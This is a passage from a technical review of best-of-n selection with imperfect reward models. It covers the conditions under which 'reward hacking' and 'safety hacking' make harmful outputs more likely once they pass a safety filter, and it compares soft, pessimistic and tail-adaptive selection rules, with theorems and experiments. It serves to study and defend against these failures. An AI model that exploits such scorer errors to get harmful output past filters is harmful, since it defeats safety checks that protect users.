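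Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that distribution has one of three shapes. The shape depends only on whether the upper tail of the scores is light, heavy, or cut off at a fixed maximum. We can therefore compare two groups at large $n$ using only their upper tails and sizes.

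Small $n$ is different. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns:

| Correct responses win most pairs | Group that dominates the extreme scores | Accuracy as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 1 |
| No | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 1 |
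| Yes | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Incorrect | Falls towards 0 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had already listed the same four outcomes for true reward, calling a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". Yano and colleagues add a way to tell from the two score distributions which pattern will occur. They call the pattern in the third row reward hacking, and it is the most misleading because a test with a small $n$ gives encouraging results.

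For normal distributions the conditions are simple. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' scores, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of the incorrect ones. Reward hacking occurs when $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, so that the incorrect responses have a lower average score but a wider spread. The largest of $m$ normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Ignoring the sizes of the two groups and setting the maxima equal gives

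$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$$

and therefore a turning point at

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. The turning point is then at about 7 candidates if the mean gap is 1, about 3,000 if it is 2, and 66 million if it is 3. Small changes in the scorer can thus move the turning point from a routine number of candidates to an infeasible one.

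Even when correct responses dominate the highest scores, the failure probability falls more slowly with $n$ if the scorer is imperfect. A perfect scorer gives a failure probability of $(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially. If an imperfect scorer's scores are normally distributed, with a wider spread among correct responses, the failure probability falls only as a power of $n$.

### The test on 2,878 problem–model pairs

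Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. The problems covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the responses, and the researchers simulated best-of-n selection by drawing $n$ responses from each set of 10,000, repeating this 1,000 times.

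The conditions for reward hacking were common. Correct responses had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and in 71% they also had the smaller spread. Yet accuracy over all problems kept rising. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5% at $n = 32$ to 39.5% at $n = 8{,}192$. On the problems where hacking occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. That fall is probably so large partly because of how these problems were chosen, since a single wrong answer with a very high score is enough to make the final selection wrong at large $n$.

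Overall accuracy improves even though 71% of cases meet the condition, perhaps because the turning point in many of them lies beyond 10,000 candidates. Dataset-wide averages for the same reward model give a turning point of about 120 candidates for grade-school problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For competition problems answered by the much weaker Pythia-12B, the two spreads are nearly equal and the turning point is extremely large.

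Variance is also a poor measure of the upper tail when scores are lopsided. On the grade-school problems, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side under all six reward models. Part of the extra spread therefore comes from very low scores, which don't help a response get selected. For three of the reward models, only 20% to 45% of the incorrect-answer score distributions that Yano and colleagues checked passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality. Comparing upper tails works for any distribution, but the rule about standard deviations applies only where scores are close to normal.

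The discussion so far concerns correctness. Incorrect answers to a mathematics problem are usually common, but harmful responses may be extremely rare, which changes the probability calculation.

### A harmful class of 1 in 10,000

In the running example, $n$ candidates contain about $n/10{,}000$ harmful responses, so the highest harmful score is the maximum over a much smaller group. Yano and colleagues give a version of the crossing condition that includes the group sizes, but they don't use it in their calculations because it made very little difference to accuracy. Including the group sizes makes a very large difference when one class is rare.

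Let harmless responses have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful ones mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The scorer doesn't favour harm on average, but it is less reliable on harmful responses. The simple formula for $n^*$ gives 1, since the means are equal. With the group sizes included, the maxima cross when

$$\sqrt{2\log n} = 1.5\sqrt{2\log(np)}$$

(rounding the harmless share up to 1), which gives $\log n = 1.8\log(1/p)$, or $n \approx 16$ million.

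It would be a mistake to conclude that best-of-n selection is safe up to that point. The crossing marks where a harmful winner becomes about as likely as a harmless one, and the probability starts rising from 1 in 10,000 long before. The exact probability that the selected response is harmful is

$$np\int f_h(s)\,\big[(1-p)F_0(s) + p\,F_h(s)\big]^{n-1}\,ds$$

where $f_h$ is the density of harmful scores, and $F_0$ and $F_h$ are the fractions of harmless and harmful responses that score below $s$. The first column of results below comes from integrating this numerically. The other two columns change the harmful scores, and every entry is the factor by which selection multiplies the harm probability.

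| Candidates $n$ | Harmful mean 0, spread 1.5 | Harmful mean −1, spread 1.5 | Harmful mean −1, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2.9 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 7.4 | 0.013 |

With equal means and a wider harmful spread, the harm probability rises from 1 in 10,000 with one candidate to 5.4 in 10,000 with 100. Each further tenfold increase in $n$ roughly triples it. It reaches 6.5% at a million candidates and 25% at 16 million, the estimated crossing point, but doesn't pass one half until just under 100 million. The estimate is too low because $\sqrt{2\log m}$ overstates the typical maximum of $m$ normal scores. The error is larger for the harmful group because that group is smaller and its wider spread multiplies the error by 1.5.

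The score densities explain the early rise. A harmful response is 57 times as likely as a harmless one to score close to 4, so about 57 in 10,000 responses with such scores are harmful. With 10,000 candidates, the winning score is usually around 4, and the selected response is harmful about 58 times in 10,000.

The middle column shows reward hacking for a rare harm. A developer who compared one candidate with four would find that selection cut harmful responses almost in half. But at 100 candidates the benefit is gone, and at 1,000 the probability of harm is almost three times what it was without selection.

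All of these factors are well below the factor-of-$n$ cap.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Developers often discard candidates that a safety classifier flags, then rank the rest with a reward model. Wachi and colleagues divide the failures of this method into two stages. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses that get past the filter. Amplification is the increase that follows when the reward model ranks the remaining responses. The researchers call it "safety hacking" when the returned response has passed the filter but is unsafe.

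In the running example, the effects of the filter and selection multiply. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful responses, and almost no harmless ones, cuts the harm probability to 1 in 100,000. If the harmful responses it misses score like the others in the first column of the table, best-of-100 selection raises the probability to 5.4 in 100,000. Together, the filter and selection reduce the original harm probability by 46%, compared with 90% for the filter alone.

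Their first theorem bounds the probability of safety hacking for any distribution of scores. Let $a(t)$ be the probability that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $b(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Then for every threshold $t$,

$$(1-a)^n-(1-a-b)^n \;\le\; \Pr(\text{safety hacking}) \;\le\; 1-(1-b)^n+(1-a-b)^n$$

The left side is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate scores above $t$ and no safe one does, which guarantees an unsafe winner. The right side is 1 minus the probability that at least one safe candidate scores above $t$ and no unsafe one does. The best $t$ can be chosen separately for each side. In the Gaussian example with equal means, a filter that lets everything through and 10,000 candidates, the bounds are 0.29% and 1.7%, and the exact value is 0.58%.

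Suppose that 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe response. Setting $t$ at the highest safe score makes $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$, so the lower bound is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% at 100 candidates and 99% at 500.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which safety hacking becomes certain as $n$ grows. The probability of an unsafe winner goes to 1 if, above some threshold that rises with $n$, the expected number of safe candidates goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe candidates grows without limit. The unsafe group can be any size as long as it isn't empty. High average accuracy in the filter and the reward model doesn't prevent this. In the two-output example from the previous section, with an unsafe share of 1 in 10,000, a filter whose scores run from 0 to 1 can have a root-mean-square error below 0.01, and about 10,000 candidates are still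 enough to make an unsafe response likely.

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the spread of the reward errors determined whether drawing more candidates raised or lowered the hacking rate. Of the candidates, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. Unsafe responses had a lower true reward than safe ones (0.2 against 0.8), but their reward errors had a larger standard deviation (1.0 against 0.2). The hacking rate rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the standard deviation was 0.2 for both classes, the rate fell to zero by 32 candidates.

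### Filtered selection with language models

The language-model experiments used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, acted as the filter, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the responses that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project determined which responses counted as unsafe. All rates below exclude cases where the filter rejected every candidate.

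The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With 256 candidates, cases where every response that passed the filter was unsafe accounted for only 1.6 percentage points. Another 11.7 points came from cases where an unsafe response outscored at least one safe competitor. Picking at random among the responses that passed the filter did not produce the same increase, so the ranking was responsible.

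When Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B replaced Beaver as the reward model, the unsafe rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as $n$ grew. Everything else stayed the same, including the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels. The share of cases without any safe competitor was again 1.6%, but unsafe responses beat safe competitors in 5.3% of cases, compared with 11.7% under Beaver.

Beaver's origin probably explains part of the difference. It comes from Safe RLHF, which trains one model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate "cost" model on judgements of harm (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). Wachi and colleagues used only the helpfulness model. Training on helpfulness alone does little to make a scorer rate refusals of harmful requests more highly.

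A second filter, ShieldGemma, gave a weaker version of the Beaver result. The unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. When safe and unsafe responses had both passed the filter, an unsafe one had the top score 35% of the time.

These increases are small compared with those possible under the theorems. A rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is a factor of about 1.5 after a 256-fold increase in candidates. However, 9.1% is an average, and for many prompts unsafe responses were not rare to begin with. If half the responses to a prompt are unsafe, selection can at most double that share. The experiment therefore confirms that selection can amplify harmful responses and that the choice of reward model can reverse this effect, but it does not measure how strongly selection amplifies a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses.

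### When more candidates make the selected response safer

Drawing more candidates makes a harmful output less likely when harmful responses score lower on average than harmless ones and their scores are no more spread out. In the last column of the Gaussian table, the harmful scores are one standard deviation below the harmless ones and equally spread out. Selecting from 16 candidates cuts the probability of harm about eightfold, selecting from 100 cuts it about 19-fold, and it keeps falling as $n$ grows. The scorer doesn't need to be a good detector of harm, since one with this gap would rank a harmless response above a harmful one only 76% of the time.

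The Skywork result is the clearest measurement of this in a language model, although Skywork is a general reward model, not a safety scorer. Wachi and colleagues add that a favourable ranking with up to 256 candidates may not hold at larger $n$.

Chittepu and colleagues ranked candidates by $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is a helpfulness score, $c$ a harm score and $\lambda$ the weight on harm. With $\lambda = 0$, best-of-n selection produced highly harmful responses to prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. With the weight set to satisfy a limit on average harm (0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B), the responses were much less harmful according to separate reward and cost models. The experiment varied the weight, not the number of candidates, so it shows the benefit of improving the scorer more than the benefit of increasing $n$.

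But when a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the same kinds of responses from 1 to 10, its harmlessness ratings hardly changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini was conflating harmlessness with helpfulness, because its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. That is plausible, but the size of the safety gain still depends on which judge one trusts.

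Evidence on correctness also suggests that outright failures are uncommon at ordinary values of $n$. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few cases where the top-scoring responses were worse than average, all in code generation. They also produced a failure by giving a reward model called Tulu only the answers to mathematics problems, without the questions. The best $n$ then fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at 256 candidates was 6 percentage points below the peak.

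But a pool of 32 responses is too small to show what happens at $n = 1{,}000$. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the scorer's behaviour in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has almost no effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$, so a scorer can look sound at every value of $n$ tested and fail at the next. Checking the scorer is even harder when harmful responses are rare. In the running example with the wider harmful spread, only about six of the 100 or so harmful responses in a million draws would score above the 99th percentile, the region that matters most for best-of-100 selection. Stopping the draws early or limiting how far selection can favour the top scores can reduce the risk without precise knowledge of that region. The section "Selection rules that limit amplification" discusses both.

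## Selection rules that limit amplification

Raising $n$ in best-of-n selection gives more chances of finding a good response, but it also shifts more probability to the very highest scores, where the scorer's worst mistakes are concentrated. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace the method's main weakness to $n$ controlling both effects. Most alternatives separate them, so a developer can draw many candidates without favouring the top score so strongly.

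An early form of the idea is quantilization, choosing at random among the options that are good enough instead of taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching for the most extreme apple may leave only bad ones to choose from. If "good enough" means the top 10% of scores, no response can become more than 10 times as likely. In the running example, the harm probability then stays at or below 1 in 1,000, however many candidates the developer draws.

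### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws and scores $n$ candidates as usual, then picks one at random, giving candidate $i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. This is the softmax again, applied to whole responses. The number $\lambda$ works like a temperature, but it acts on scores and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature $T$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the rule becomes plain best-of-n. When $\lambda$ is very large, every candidate is equally likely to win, which amounts to a single draw. (Some papers, including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use $\lambda$ for the inverse of this quantity.)

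*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) derives the exact factor by which the rule changes a response's probability. For a response with score $r$, it is the average of

$$\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{n}\left(e^{r/\lambda}+\sum_{j=2}^{n}e^{r_j/\lambda}\right)}$$

over the scores of the other $n-1$ candidates. The denominator is the mean of $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ over the candidates. As $n$ grows, this mean settles at its value for the whole reference distribution, so every response's probability ends up multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. Statisticians call the result an exponentially tilted distribution. It is also the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

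If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

and the paper proves that no rate faster than $1/n$ holds in general. The constant matters a great deal. At $n = 100$ the bound is 0.014 nats for $\lambda = 0.5$ but 55 nats for $\lambda = 0.1$, where guaranteeing even 0.01 nats takes about 550,000 candidates. Long responses make matters worse. In a simplified model where a response's score is the average of independent per-token scores, the number of candidates needed for a given tilt per token grows exponentially with length.

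In the bathtub example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and many candidates, soft best-of-n returns response A 79% of the time, B 15% and C 5.6%. Plain best-of-16 almost never returns B, even though B is a good answer. But soft best-of-n returns the harmful response D, which has the lowest score, about 4 times in 100 million, compared with once in $10^{64}$ for plain best-of-16.

The more worrying case is a rare harmful class at the top of the ranking. Suppose that harmless responses all score 0 and harmful ones score 1. As long as a set of candidates rarely contains two harmful responses, the harm probability rises by a factor of about

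$$\frac{n\,w}{n-1+w}, \qquad w = e^{1/\lambda}$$

This factor can exceed neither $n$ nor $w$. The table gives exact values for $p$ = 1 in 10,000.

| $\lambda$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 14.5 | 60 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 99 | 4,700 |
| Plain best-of-n | 16 | 100 | 6,300 |

With soft best-of-n, a developer can go from 16 candidates to 10,000 with almost no extra risk at $\lambda = 0.5$, but gets almost no protection at $\lambda = 0.1$. Protection depends on the score gap relative to $\lambda$, so a scorer that occasionally overrates a response by $10\lambda$ produces the result in the second-to-last row.

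Softening also weakens selection when the scorer is right. If harmful responses score one point below the rest, soft best-of-16 with $\lambda = 0.5$ cuts the probability of harm only sevenfold, whereas plain best-of-16 nearly eliminates it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reaches a matching conclusion about average quality, finding that smoothing reduces reward hacking and helps most when the scorer is poor.

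### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues replace the exponential with a straight line. Their rule multiplies each response's probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r - t}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and the threshold $t$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions, this one has the highest average score after a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence from the reference distribution. They call the rule pessimistic because it treats a very high score on a rare response as a probable mistake.

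The algorithm has two stages. It first draws $n$ responses and finds the $t$ at which the average factor among them is 1. It then goes through a set of responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its factor divided by the largest possible factor, and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw. (In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reuse the same responses for both stages.)

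If scores span a range $R$, the threshold is at most $\beta$ below the minimum score, so no response becomes more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.25$, the cap is 5. Exponential tilting with $\lambda = 0.25$ can make a response up to $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely. In the running example, even a scorer that gives every harmful response the top score can raise the probability of harm to at most 5 in 10,000, regardless of the number of candidates.

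The paper's guarantee concerns average quality. Huang and colleagues show that for plain best-of-n, the shortfall from the best achievable quality can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the scores over the reference distribution. In the running example, if the scorer is perfect on harmless responses but overrates each harmful one by the full range of scores, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01 of that range. At 10,000 candidates, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ equals the whole range, and a harmful winner also becomes likely.

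For pessimistic selection, once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \beta C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

Here $C^*$ measures how rare the best responses are. If the ideal policy picks evenly from the best 1% of the model's outputs, $C^* = 100$. The bound does not contain $n$, so drawing more candidates does not weaken the guarantee. The best choice of $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^*}$, which makes the shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. Even with an ideal $n$, plain best-of-n in general achieves only a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.046 with plain best-of-n and 0.01 with the best $\beta$.

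A developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C^*$. The cap of $1 + R/\beta$ is the part that matters for safety, because a guarantee on average quality does very little to limit rare harm. If a harmful response scores 0 and a good one scores 1, a tenfold rise in the rate of harmful responses, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, lowers average quality by less than 0.001.

The measured gains from pessimistic selection are modest. Huang and colleagues compared it with plain best-of-n using the model Phi-3-Mini, three sets of questions and four reward models. Best-of-n had 8,192 candidates, and pessimistic selection used its best $\beta$. Pessimistic selection was ahead in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The gap was clearest for the weakest reward model on grade-school mathematics, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% and pessimistic selection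 raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model on the same problems, best-of-n was slightly ahead.

### Pessimistic selection after a safety filter

Wachi and colleagues apply the same idea to candidates that have passed a safety filter. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass, and let $P$ be the probability that the selected response is unsafe. Their measure of concentration, $C$, is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the selected distribution from the filtered one, so the chi-squared limit given earlier becomes

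$$|P - \kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let $f$ be the factor by which selection changes a response's probability, and let $b$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The change in the unsafe share, $P-\kappa$, is the average of $(f-1)(b-\kappa)$. Its size is therefore at most the product of the root-mean-squares of $f-1$ and $b-\kappa$, which are $\sqrt{C-1}$ and $\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}$.

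With $\kappa$ = 1 in 10,000 and $C = 5$, the chi-squared bound allows $P$ to reach about 2%. This is a weak guarantee for a system that draws few candidates, because plain best-of-n keeps $P$ below $n\kappa$, which is tighter until about 200 candidates have passed the filter. Beyond that, the chi-squared bound is tighter because it stays at about 2% for any $n$.

The 2% bound holds for every distribution with $C = 5$, including one that makes unsafe responses 200 times as likely and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Wachi and colleagues propose a rule that prevents such extreme amplification by clipping scores to a fixed range $R$ before applying the linear weights. With clipping, neither $C$ nor the factor by which any single response becomes more likely can exceed $1 + R/\beta$. Choosing $R/\beta = 4$ therefore keeps $P$ at or below 5 in 10,000, a fortieth of the general bound.

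In a simulation where unsafe responses were rare but overrated, plain selection returned an unsafe response almost every time, while the clipped linear rule did so far less often. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Beaver reward model, the clipped linear rule also stayed closer than plain selection to the unsafe rate of a random pick. But with the Skywork reward model, which tends to rank unsafe responses lower, this pessimistic rule did worse than plain selection because it limits the effect of a good ranking as well as a bad one. At 256 candidates, it returned an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection and 9.1% for a single candidate.

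### Comparing the rules at the same average score

Any of these rules can reach a given average score, so a fair comparison holds that average fixed. With the normal score distributions from the previous section, where harmless responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plain best-of-16 gives an average score of 1.77. Exponential tilting reaches the same average with $\lambda = 0.57$, and linear weighting without clipping does so with $\beta = 0.12$. Each entry is the factor by which a rule multiplies the harm probability, with enough candidates for the two softer rules to converge.

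| Rule | Harmful mean 0, spread 1.5 | Harmful mean −1, spread 1.5 | Harmful mean −1, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Linear (pessimistic) | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Exponential (soft best-of-n) | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

Plain best-of-16 does slightly better than the pessimistic rule and much better than the exponential one because it amplifies responses with extreme scores less. A response that scores 4 becomes 16 times as likely under best-of-16, 27 times as likely under linear weighting and 246 times as likely under exponential tilting.

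Soft best-of-n with many candidates can be riskier than plain best-of-n with few. The pessimistic rule's advantage is that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen $n$. When the number of candidates increases from 16 to 10,000, the plain rule's factor in the first column rises from 2.2 to 58, while the linear rule's stays near 2.4. This fits the experiments by Huang and colleagues, who found the clearest gains over best-of-n when $n$ was very large and the scorer was weak. They also note that best-of-n may be good enough in some cases if the developer can tune $n$ well.

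### Adjusting the caution to the prompt

Both of the later methods here start from the complaint that pessimistic selection gives up too much when the scorer is good. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, let the scores for each prompt decide how cautious to be. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and look at how closely the best ones crowd towards 1. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, the tail index is

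$$h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

where $K$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. This is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool of extreme value theory. A large $h$ means that many responses lie close to the maximum, and Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail. (This is not the sense used earlier, which applies to unbounded scores.)

The rule then sets $\alpha = 1 + h/(h + h_0)$, where $h_0$ is the median tail index across prompts, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to

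$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear. A prompt with the median tail index gets $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives a squared weight. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the exponential weight can raise a response's probability at most 55-fold, the squared weight at most 9-fold and the linear weight at most 5-fold.

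Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions. Plain and soft best-of-n eventually lost quality as $n$ grew, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher quality than the pessimistic rule and did not later decline. Hsu and colleagues list several weaknesses of Best-of-Tails: the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, the formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic, and the method can go wrong when the distribution of scores has more than one peak.

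The last weakness is serious for rare harms. A set of 1,000 candidates usually contains no response from a 1-in-10,000 class, so the tail index is estimated from harmless responses alone. When a harmful response does appear and scores far above otherwise middling candidates, it barely changes the average over the top 30 or so. The prompt still looks light-tailed, so the rule sets weights close to exponential. Hsu and colleagues recommend selecting aggressively in that situation because a lone high scorer may be an outstanding answer, but it may equally be harmful.

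Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. At selection time, they subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each candidate's score and return the candidate with the highest adjusted score. They assume that the reward model is least reliable where the network predicts poorly. On grade-school problems answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the accuracy of plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates, while selecting by adjusted score gave 81.1%.

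On a harder set of reasoning tasks, very different from the network's training data, accuracy at 512 candidates was 1.7% with the plain scores and 11.0% with the adjusted ones. Ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response gave 22.1%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from relying less on an inaccurate reward model.

Yu and colleagues tested their method only on reasoning problems, so its effect on harmful outputs is unknown. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, a harmful answer might well look atypical and lose points, but so would an unusual harmless answer, and a harmful answer in an ordinary style might lose none. The method changes the scores but still returns the highest-scoring answer, so, like plain best-of-n, it can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$.

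### Choosing or cutting short the number of candidates

HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keeps the selection rule and tunes its setting. The developer collects a sample of responses with both the everyday score and a trusted measure of quality, perhaps from a more expensive judge. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality at score quantile $u$. Best-of-n then gives an expected quality of $\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}du$, and setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

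$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

HedgeTune solves this numerically. The paper proves that expected quality has at most one turning point as $n$ varies, so there is no second peak. For soft best-of-n, with scores replaced by their quantiles, the corresponding condition is that score and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected responses.

One of the paper's tests used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the relation between score and quality reversed for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-n. When a scorer was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection.

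The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of candidates is 1 plus a Poisson random variable with mean $\mu$. This method very closely approximates exponential tilting of score quantiles with only one parameter. The top response becomes $\mu + 1$ times as likely, so the cap on amplification equals the average number of candidates.

HedgeTune maximises average quality, which can be the wrong target when harm is rare. Suppose that true quality equals the score quantile, except that the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 responses are harmful and have quality 0. Average quality then peaks at 0.98 when $n$ is about 100, but the harm probability has risen from 0.01% to 1%. If the developer instead assigns each harmful response a quality of −99, the best $n$ falls to 9. The choice of $n$ therefore depends on how heavily the developer penalises harm, and on whether the calibration sample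 contains any harmful responses. The paper's larger experiment used 12,600 responses per prompt. If 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful, a sample of that size would have a 28% chance of containing none of them.

Yano and colleagues' early-stopping rule needs no calibration labels. As candidates arrive, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores, treating the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the component with the lower mean has the wider spread, the rule computes the turning point $n^*$ from the formula in the previous section and stops sampling once the number of candidates reaches $n^*$. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation is unreliable for smaller sets.

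With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, the rule beat plain best-of-n on the problems where hacking occurred, and it used far fewer candidates. Where accuracy rose steadily with $n$, the rule did not improve accuracy, as expected, since all it can do is stop sampling. Yano and colleagues warn that the rule needs further study when incorrect answers score higher on average, because the two labels are then reversed.

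This rule cannot detect a harmful class that makes up 1 in 10,000 responses. The first 32 candidates include a harmful one 0.3% of the time, and a single point cannot define a component of the mixture. The two fitted components will describe some other division, such as long and short answers. Stopping early still reduces the risk, but only because fewer candidates are drawn. The probability of returning a harmful response is at most $p$ times the average number drawn.

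### Harmful outliers and excellent outliers

Soft best-of-n, pessimistic selection, Best-of-Tails and early stopping use only the scores. If two prompts have the same score distribution, but the rare top-scoring responses are excellent for one and harmful for the other, these rules return those responses equally often for both prompts. A rule that limits a rare harmful class to 5 times its original probability therefore puts the same limit on a rare excellent class. In the bathtub example, such a rule could raise response C, the best answer, from 1% to at most 5%, whereas best-of-16 raises it to 15%.

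Limiting concentration reduces how much selection adds to the share of unsafe responses, but it does not identify which of the remaining responses are unsafe. HedgeTune avoids this problem only to the extent that its calibration sample contains the harm in question, and Yu and colleagues' method only to the extent that harmful responses look unusual. Wachi and colleagues make the same point about filtered candidates.

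A limit on amplification therefore works best when combined with a filter or scorer that separates harmful from harmless responses. In the running example, a filter that blocks 90% of harmful responses, followed by a rule with a cap of 5, keeps the harm probability at or below 5 in 100,000 for any number of candidates. With Skywork, a better scorer, plain selection returned unsafe responses less often than a single draw did. A cap on amplification alone cannot guarantee such a reduction.

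## How temperature and truncation change next-token probabilities

Best-of-n selection and its softer variants reweight a reference distribution, which depends on the sampling settings. These settings can change the probability of rare outputs more than selection does. Choosing among 16 candidates makes a rare response at most 16 times as likely, but raising the temperature from 1 to 2 can make a rare token almost 100 times as likely.

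### The odds rule

Take any two tokens $a$ and $b$. When we divide one probability by the other, the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P_T(a)}{P_T(b)} = e^{(z_a-z_b)/T} = \left(\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Temperature $T$ therefore raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$, regardless of the other tokens in the vocabulary. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, or odds of 76 to 1. At temperature 3, the probabilities were 34.4% and 8.1%, or odds of 4.2 to 1, which is about the cube root of 76, as expected.

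Suppose that the first token in the running example determines whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer, and that at temperature 1 the model complies once in 10,000 tries.

| Temperature | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.7 | 1.9 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.3 | 8.4 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |

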